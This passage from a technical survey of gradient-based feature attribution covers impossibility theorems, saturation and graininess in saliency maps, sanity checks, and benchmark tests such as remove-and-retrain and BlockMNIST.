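The decomposition accounts for the output but can still give $x$ no credit for changing it. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two biases, an outer and an inner 1. At $x = 2$, the outer bias gets 1, and the inner bias and $x$ get 0. At $x = 0$, the outer bias gets 1, the inner bias gets −1, and $x$ gets 0. Changing $x$ from 2 to 0 therefore changes only the inner bias's score. The bias terms also depend on how the network is written. For non-negative inputs, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x + 1) - 1$ are the same function, but only the second has bias terms, 1 and −1.

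In a convolutional network, each filter applies its bias at every position, so its bias terms form an image. Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values of these images and of gradient × input, rescale them, and combine them into a single heatmap called FullGrad. Like other saliency maps, FullGrad has one number per pixel, and they acknowledge that the same impossibility result applies to it.

### Removing any number of features

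*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2018) defines Sensitivity-n, a property that covers both removing one feature at a time, as in occlusion, and removing all features at once, as in completeness. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of $n$ features, the group's scores add up to the fall in output when the whole group is set to its baseline values. Completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features.

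No scores can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 for either $x_1x_2$ or $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. For the product, Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 1, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1. For the minimum, Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, but Sensitivity-2 still requires a sum of 1.

Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone. If Sensitivity-n also holds for every other $n$, the effect of removing any group of features must equal the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. Linear models have this property, and so does any model without interactions between features. In all other models, every method violates Sensitivity-n for at least one $n$, so a user has to decide which removals the scores should predict.

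### Explanations as linear fits

Han and colleagues make a similar point without axioms. They treat an attribution as the weights of a linear model that imitates the network over some set of inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, returns the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla F(x + \xi) - w\big\|^2$$

because the best constant guess for a varying quantity, under squared error, is its mean. They show that eight popular methods fit this description and differ mainly in the inputs over which the linear model has to fit. (The eight include LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values.)

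| Method | Inputs over which the linear model has to fit |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Copies with vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with noise of a chosen size |
| Gradient × input | Copies scaled by factors just below 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies scaled by factors between 0 and 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Copies with some features set to zero |

The "no free lunch" theorem states that even if an explanation fits the network well over one set of input changes, there is another set over which its error is at least the distance between the network and the nearest linear model. This is because any linear function must be at least that far from the network at some point, and one can choose a set that contains the point. We therefore learn little from the theorem about any particular method, but it shows that no explanation can meaningfully be called the best until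 someone specifies which input changes it should describe.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method with a test they call model recovery. If the network is linear, the explanation should return its weights. For $F(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, the raw gradient returns the weight 2 and passes. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns 6, which fails the test but satisfies completeness. Both methods work as intended, but the gradient does better on model recovery and Integrated Gradients does better on the 2017 axioms.

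The choice of test can determine which explanation method does best, as an experiment by Han and colleagues shows. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, with less change counting as better. When they set those features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best.

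### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when a method is complete and linear, a positive attribution does not in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. Three functions of one feature, each with input 1 and baseline 0, show why.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope near 1 | Score from any complete method |
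|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2/3)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $x + 4\,\text{ReLU}(1/2 - x)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline $0$. The functions $x$ and $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2/3)$ get the same score, but a small increase in the input raises the first and lowers the second. The functions $x$ and $x + 4\,\text{ReLU}(1/2 - x)$ are identical near the input but get opposite scores. Completeness makes the score depend on the output at the baseline, and a model can behave in any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input.

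The theorem turns this into a statement about inference. A user sees an attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as rising or falling. Let the true-negative rate and true-positive rate of the user's decision rule be the worst rates over all models that show each behaviour. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

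$$\text{true-negative rate} + \text{true-positive rate} \le 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution already achieves a total of 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature's range extends beyond the neighbourhood and that the baseline lies at least partly outside it, as a black image does for most pixels that aren't nearly black. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified inside the neighbourhood and take any piecewise linear form outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the specified behaviour is also piecewise linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, meet both of the theorem's requirements for attribution methods.

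The proof constructs models that depend only on feature $j$, so the feature's score must equal the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline. Changing the function elsewhere while keeping its behaviour near the input fixed can produce any score. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which are compatible. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

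The raw gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for small enough perturbations, the gradient perfectly distinguishes models that respond to a feature from models that barely do. As written, their proposition uses one perturbation size for all models, but no single size works for every ReLU network. For any $\delta$, a unit that switches on at a distance of $\delta/2$ can make the output rise steeply while the gradient at the input is zero, the same as for a constant function. The result holds if the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. By the error bound for first-order approximations, any $\delta$ up to $\epsilon/(2L)$ is then small enough to separate output changes above $\delta\epsilon$ from those below $\delta\epsilon/2$. The gradient's guarantee therefore also depends on knowing a bound such as $L$, which the explanation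 doesn't provide.

### One trained network

These theorems are about whole classes of models, but training selects particular ones, and a trained network might rarely contain the bends that the proofs construct. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution disagrees in sign with the slope at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of the models.

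They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested how well the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

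In the image result, the gradient did poorly at estimating the effect of a modest change to one pixel, which it should be good at. The result comes from only ten sampled pixels per image, and some of the effects may have been too small to measure well, since smaller perturbations sometimes didn't change the computed output at all. Still, it suggests that a 10% change in a pixel can already be too large for the gradient to be reliable.

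A user who knows exactly which change matters can avoid the problem by running the model on changed inputs. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that explanations of single decisions are informative only if one also knows that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable for nearby inputs.

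Theorems of this kind cannot supply that knowledge. It depends on quantities that vary between trained networks, such as how much an image can change before the gradient changes substantially, and how much the gradient at the input differs from the average gradient along the path to a baseline. A proof also cannot settle whether a user should care about small changes, the removal of one feature or the removal of all of them, because a user can legitimately ask about any of these.

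## Measurements of gradients in trained image networks

Researchers have measured gradients in several trained image networks to see whether the failures that theory allows occur in practice.

### Fading a photograph to black

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. They took thirty random photographs, multiplied every pixel value by a factor $\alpha$ running from 0 (black) to 1 (the original), and recorded the probability of the network's top class. The curve flattened for every photograph, and for most at about $\alpha = 0.2$, a fifth of the original brightness. Curves that ended well below one also flattened, as did the class scores and the activations in intermediate layers, so the upper limit of one on probabilities does not fully explain the flattening.

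In one of the researchers' examples, the network correctly labelled a photograph of a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in its gradient map lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient had failed to measure importance. That conclusion is fair if importance means contribution to the prediction, because the network evidently didn't need those areas. The test doesn't show that the map was wrong about local sensitivity, since a network can respond to slight changes in a background it doesn't need.

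The researchers had expected a good network not to saturate, because saturated gradients are known to hinder training. They suggested that gradients flatten only after the network has learned the important features well. The extent of saturation varies between networks. In a model that screens molecules for drug activity, they found it only in the last tenth of the scale.

These maps show the gradient of a probability, which also shrinks whenever the probability is close to one. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* by using class scores. In their example, Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, classified a photograph of a harvester. Along the line from a grey image to the photograph, the class score rose mostly in the first third and then stayed nearly constant. The gradient's magnitude spiked during the rise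 and stayed well above zero even where the score was nearly constant.

The score can stay flat while the gradient is large because fading the image moves it in only one direction. The slope in that direction is the sum of all the derivatives, each multiplied by the change in its pixel, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. The hand-worked network has a gradient of $(3, -6, 3)$ at $(4, 1, 2)$, but raising all three inputs by the same small amount leaves its score at 13. This kind of saturation differs from the flat part of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where the derivative is zero. The harvester's saliency map contains nonzero derivatives whose effects nearly cancel in the direction that had raised the score.

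Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole line, so Miglani and colleagues could measure how much the flat stretch contributed to its scores. They cut the line at the first point where the class score had made 90% of its total change, and computed separate scores for the two parts. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. A cosine similarity of 1 means both parts produce the same pattern of scores, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

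| Network | Position of the cut (0 to 1) | Size of the later part's scores relative to the earlier part's | Cosine similarity of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.47 |

The later part's scores have a much larger total magnitude than the earlier part's, but most of them cancel, so they add up to only 10% of the change in the class score, as completeness requires. Miglani and colleagues attribute the larger magnitude to the length of the flat stretch. That fits Inception-v3, but in VGG-19 the two parts are about equally long on average, so length alone probably doesn't explain it. Cutting the path where the class score reaches 90% also doesn't guarantee that the later part is flat, because the score can overshoot and come back down.

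A saliency map uses the gradient at the end of the line, so the low similarities suggest that it has little in common with the gradients that accompanied the rise in the score. The later part of the line was also less stable. When the researchers added small random changes to the image, the scores from that part changed by up to 67% of their overall size in Inception-v3, compared with 53% for the earlier part. Some later methods try to avoid the problem by changing the path. *IG2* (2024), for example, replaces the straight line with a path built from gradients that bypasses the saturated area.

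### Grainy maps

The raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, many of them in the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accepted that these scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, but proposed that the dots appear because derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. To illustrate this, they gradually added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a photograph. The first and last images were indistinguishable to a human, and Inception v3 classified every image in the sequence correctly. Yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

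This measurement covers one pixel in one photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture. The rest of their evidence is visual. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, produced more coherent maps in a random sample of 200 images that they inspected. Adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps. They conceded that SmoothGrad's sharpening effect could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. A map's appearance also depends partly on how it is displayed. A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, and unless the software caps the top one per cent, the map can look almost entirely black.

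In the same year, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such fluctuations. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths that lead from an input to the output. A path adds the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Of all the paths through $L$ layers, a share of $1/2^L$ is active for one input and $1/4^L$ for both. If the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients alike:

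$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

Many networks since 2015 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This provides paths that are always active, and these paths slow the decay. Combining skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows the decay much further.

| Network with random weights | Correlation of gradients | 10 layers | 50 layers |
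|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | $10^{-15}$ |
| Skip connections | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.06 | 0.0000006 |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.3 | 0.14 |

Balduzzi and colleagues also computed gradients for pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In 50-layer networks, the gradients lost their visible structure, an effect the researchers call shattering, unless the networks had skip connections. But the theorem describes networks before training, and the researchers expected training to reduce shattering. The theorem's assumption about shared units also excludes pairs of nearly identical photographs, because they activate almost the same units. These results therefore make rough gradients plausible in deep networks but don't establish how rough they are in a trained one.

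Researchers still dispute whether the grain comes from the network or from the method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes its source as uncertain. The raw gradient involves no random sampling, and computing it twice at the same image gives the same map, so the grain is a real property of the class score at that image. It remains uncertain whether detail this fine is informative about changes large enough for a person to notice.

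### Similar images, different maps

If derivatives change over imperceptible distances, someone can search for the small changes to an image that alter its map the most. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, showed that such changes can move the importance scores to other features while keeping the predicted label. In the same year, *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, by Dombrowski and colleagues, showed that changes to an image can make its map resemble a picture they had chosen. Sarpong and Commey consider such manipulation well documented.

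A small change in input can switch on a hidden unit in the hand-worked network. With $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$, the second hidden unit switches on when $x_3$ falls below 1.25.

| $x_3$ | Class score | Gradient | Brightest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 10.78 | $(3, -6, 3)$ | $x_2$ |
| 1.24 | 10.80 | $(5, -4, -5)$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ |

The score hardly changes, but the brightest input in the saliency map becomes the darkest. Both maps are correct derivatives, but a user who reads one as a description of both images will be wrong.

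Dombrowski and colleagues blamed curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes from point to point. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a model with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient is $H'(w^Tx)\,w$, and the mean value theorem limits how far it can move between two images $x$ and $x'$:

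$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

Large weights and a sharply bending activation function both loosen the bound. For the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the maximum of $H''$ is $\beta/4$, which goes to infinity as the softplus approaches the ReLU.

A single unit cannot show the kind of instability in the table, however, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The map can get brighter or darker overall, but its pattern never changes. Changing the pattern requires at least two units that respond to different combinations of inputs. For a sum of such units with output weights $v_k$ and input weights $w_k$, the same argument gives a bound with $\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|^2$ in place of $\|w\|^2$. This bound also covers changes in the pattern, but it grows with every unit added.

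In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure the stability of explanations with a reliability index, $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation under small, ordinary changes such as sensor noise. They report widespread failures among gradient-based and Shapley-value methods, on data that include CIFAR-10. Although a low index is a reason to doubt a map, a high index is no evidence that the map is right, because a method that gave every image the same scores would get a perfect index of 1. Among the measures they found more reliable are mutual information and a related statistic, which describe how strongly a feature and the output are associated across a whole dataset and, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge, don't explain individual predictions.

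### Maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether damaging a network changes its saliency maps, as it should if the maps explain the network. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

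Raw gradient maps changed in these tests, but the maps from guided backpropagation largely did not. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the unit was active and the returning signal is positive, combining the rules of ordinary backpropagation and the deconvolutional network. Its maps look crisp and seem to outline the object, which made the result a strong warning against judging maps by eye. Consistent with this result, Smilkov and colleagues found in the SmoothGrad paper that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but seemed the weakest at separating two classes of object in one photograph.

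The raw gradient's success on this test is unsurprising, because its map is by definition the derivative of the network's score and should therefore depend on the weights. The test is informative mainly about methods that alter the backward pass, since their maps aren't guaranteed to depend on the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task can produce the test's result. Both networks receive the same picture, and a white digit on a black background has few pixels worth highlighting, so the two maps may look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network. Using simple tasks of their own design, they showed that some of the 2018 conclusions may be artefacts of the data.

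In 2023, Binder and colleagues raised two further objections to randomisation tests that start from the output layer. First, a map of random, uninformative values does very well because it looks different every time. Second, randomising the upper layers doesn't change the activations below them. Strongly active units there are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a correct map should keep some of its pattern.

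The hand-worked network is an extreme case of the second objection. At $(4, 1, 2)$ only its first hidden unit is active. Changing the output weights from 3 and 2 to −1 and 4 changes the gradient from $(3, -6, 3)$ to $(-1, 2, -1)$. The absolute values, $(3, 6, 3)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$, look identical once the software rescales them for display, so the saliency map would fail the test even though the gradient is correct for both networks. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. It can still identify a method whose maps barely change when the whole network is random, because no useful explanation of a trained network should also fit an untrained one.

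### Networks with smoother gradients

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks of the 2010s. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure how grainy the maps are, and they include a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other. They decompose each map into spatial waves, from broad patches of brightness to variation between neighbouring pixels, and take the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their strength. A higher number means a grainier map. The figures are averages over 1,000 images, in units of one ten-thousandth.

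| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs, on Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| The same design with softplus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, on ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the same design with a smooth activation function roughly halved the grain, although the maps were made the same way. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random starts on each of several datasets, and the average grain consistently increased as the softplus came closer to the ReLU. This is good evidence that the activation function causes much of the grain in such networks, which supports the view that the grain belongs to the network. Depth had little effect on how quickly the fine detail tailed off. This suggests that depth matters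 less for the grain than the theory of shattering might lead one to expect, but it doesn't contradict the theory, which compares gradients at different images instead of neighbouring pixels in one map.

On the vision transformer, SmoothGrad made almost no difference, and guided backpropagation gave the same figure as the raw gradient. Guided backpropagation probably had no effect because it alters only ReLUs, and this transformer uses GELU, a smooth activation function. Additional tests suggested that the agreement between methods is due more to the transformer's design than to GELU. These results cover one transformer and measure only how grainy its maps are.

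Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the "faithfulness" in their paper's title by an explanation's gap, which they define as its distance from the raw gradient and estimate in practice by the difference in grain. SmoothGrad has a gap of 0.104 on the ReLU network, while the raw gradient has a gap of zero on every network by definition. The gap is a sensible measure of how far a method has smoothed away the network's local behaviour, but it cannot test whether local behaviour is a good explanation.

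Replacing the ReLUs in the hand-worked network with the softplus at $\beta = 0.9$ shows the effect of a smoother activation function. The gradient is then about $(3.8, -4.7, -1.1)$ at $x_3 = 1.26$ and $(3.9, -4.7, -1.2)$ at $x_3 = 1.24$, so the ranking no longer changes. But the smoothed network is a different function, and its map doesn't describe the original network any better than the original map did. Training a smoother network therefore doesn't help explain one already in use.

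Bhusal and colleagues studied another way of training for smoother gradients. Adversarial training changes each training image, within a small limit per pixel, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Bhusal and colleagues combined this with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table compares raw gradient maps for three kinds of training on three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The Gini index measures sparsity and rises towards 1 as importance becomes concentrated in a few pixels.

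| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
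| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Under random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones, and blurring reduced the change further. But adversarial training gave worse results on all three datasets by the output-side measure, which relates the change in a map to the change in the network's class scores. Blurring recovered some of the loss, but ordinary training still did best, except on ImageNette, where two other blurring filters did better. These results are compatible because adversarial training also makes the class scores steadier, so a map can change less than before but more relative to the scores.

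Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network had produced them. The students rated how much each map made them trust the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the map from the blurred network the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. The maps were for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On these datasets, the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others, although the students trusted their classifications least.

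## Tests that remove pixels or plant known features

The students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues rated how much a map made them trust a network. Their ratings show how convincing the map looks, but checking whether it is right is harder. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. A person's outline of the object can't replace that knowledge, because the network may rely on the snow around a polar bear.

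Researchers usually have no correct saliency map to compare against, so they test maps in two other ways. They remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the model's performance drops, or they build images in which they know where the useful information is.

### Deleting pixels from a finished network

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the pixels of an image by their scores, overwrites the top tenth with a neutral value such as the average colour, and runs the network again, then does the same with the next tenth, and so on. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The test takes little compute because it requires no training.

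The deletion test is flawed because the damaged images look unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues tested how much this matters by overwriting a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar look of the images. A poor ranking of pixels can score well on a deletion test if removing the top-ranked pixels makes the image look unfamiliar.

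### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy and called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network, and use it to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average value for their colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
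4. Repeat the training five times to average out chance, and repeat the whole procedure with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

A lower final accuracy indicates a better ranking. The researchers compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Their controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the network. The table gives the percentage accuracy after removal of 90% of the pixels.

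| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Signed gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The raw gradient did worse than random choice on all three collections, and also at every smaller fraction removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than a single gradient. On Birdsnap, removing 90% of the pixels by SmoothGrad's ranking left accuracy at 65.02%, only slightly lower than on intact images.

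Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels for the raw gradient by the signed derivative, so a pixel with a large negative derivative came last, whereas a saliency map puts it near the top. When they squared the gradient, which gives the same order as the absolute value, it did only slightly better than random. The raw-gradient result therefore doesn't show that a 2013-style saliency map is worse than random.

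Integrated Gradients did worse than the raw gradient on all three collections, although it satisfies completeness and Sensitivity(a). *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that it performed poorly in a remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10, and concluded that axioms cannot replace benchmarks. A method can satisfy completeness and still do poorly in this test, because completeness constrains the sum of the scores and remove-and-retrain uses only their order.

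### A different network, and the shape of the holes

Although retraining solves one problem, Srinivas and Fleuret object that it creates another, because the new network may use parts of the image that the old one ignored. In that case, the new network's accuracy doesn't explain the old one. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data and a network uses only $x_1$. The gradient $(1, 0)$ describes this network correctly. But if $x_1$ is removed and the network is retrained, the new network can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation gets the worst possible result.

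Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. To catch duplicated information, they test removing several different fractions of the pixels, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once all the copies are gone. *F-Fidelity* (2025) avoids training a new network for every explanation by fine-tuning the original on randomly masked images. The fine-tuned network stays closer to the original than a retrained one does, but it is still a different network.

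In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo dispute the reply about falling accuracy. In their counterexample, the label equals the first of two random bits. If an explanation reports which bit a model relies on, and this is the second bit half the time, then removing the reported bit removes the information about the label only half the time. A rule that always selects the first bit contains no information about the model, but it gets a perfect result because removing that bit removes the information about the label every time.

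Song and colleagues blurred the maps slightly before ranking the pixels. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant of the test designed to remove some of its biases. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. But averaging neighbouring scores can make existing information easier to use in a ranking, as averaging noisy measurements does, so the improvement alone doesn't discredit the test.

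In a simpler and more damaging comparison, Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without consulting any network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed one random rectangle. A scattered pixel's value can largely be inferred from its neighbours, but a rectangle can cover the bird's whole head, which nothing else in the image replaces. The shape of the removed area can therefore change accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Across the attribution methods they tested, the smoothness of the masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

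This probably explains part of why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad score so much better than the other methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Removing the object is some evidence that a map is useful, but the test cannot show whether the map scores well because it reflects what the network uses or because it highlights compact regions. The raw gradient's graininess lowers its score for the same reason, even if its derivatives are correct.

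### A digit next to a decoy

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) begins with a variant of remove-and-retrain. One network was trained on images that kept only the pixels with the largest absolute gradients, and another on images that kept an equal number with the smallest. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the first network should be more accurate. It was for small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient did no better than ranking them at random. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on the smallest-gradient pixels was more accurate whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels.

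This ranking ignores the sign of the derivative, so sign cannot be the cause here. The shape of the masks still could be, and nobody knows which pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph a network relies on. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the pixels that determine the class are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines across it, which is unrelated to the class.

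The trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. The predictions therefore depended on the digit. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks in networks with standard training, and only the digit in adversarially trained networks.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They tested this explanation by building a second version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks then marked the digit and left the decoy block dark. This is good evidence for their explanation because the two experiments differ only in where the digit can appear.

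A reduced version of the problem makes the mechanism visible. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A simple solution adds up the first five:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the label is 1 and sits in the second position, the input is $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The gradient is 1 for each of the first five features and 0 for the rest. It correctly excludes the positions that never contain the label, but it doesn't distinguish the one that contains it in this input. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can behave this way while separating the two classes as widely as possible. The networks they trained, with 10,000 hidden units, also weighted the five positions equally.

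This gradient correctly measures local sensitivity, because raising any of the five numbers would raise the output. It fails only as a measure of contribution. With a zero baseline, gradient × input correctly gives the second feature a score of 1 and the others 0. The axioms and the planted feature agree in this case, since the scores that satisfy completeness also identify the signal. The dummy axiom doesn't help, because the function uses all five features. In BlockMNIST, the decoy has bright pixels of its own, so multiplying by pixel values may not remove it from the map.

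Adversarial training punishes the simple sum. Let an attacker change every number by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used in this experiment. Lowering the first five numbers by 0.35 each takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the classification. A sturdier function ignores small values:

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(x_j - 0.35) - \text{ReLU}(-x_j - 0.35)\big]$$

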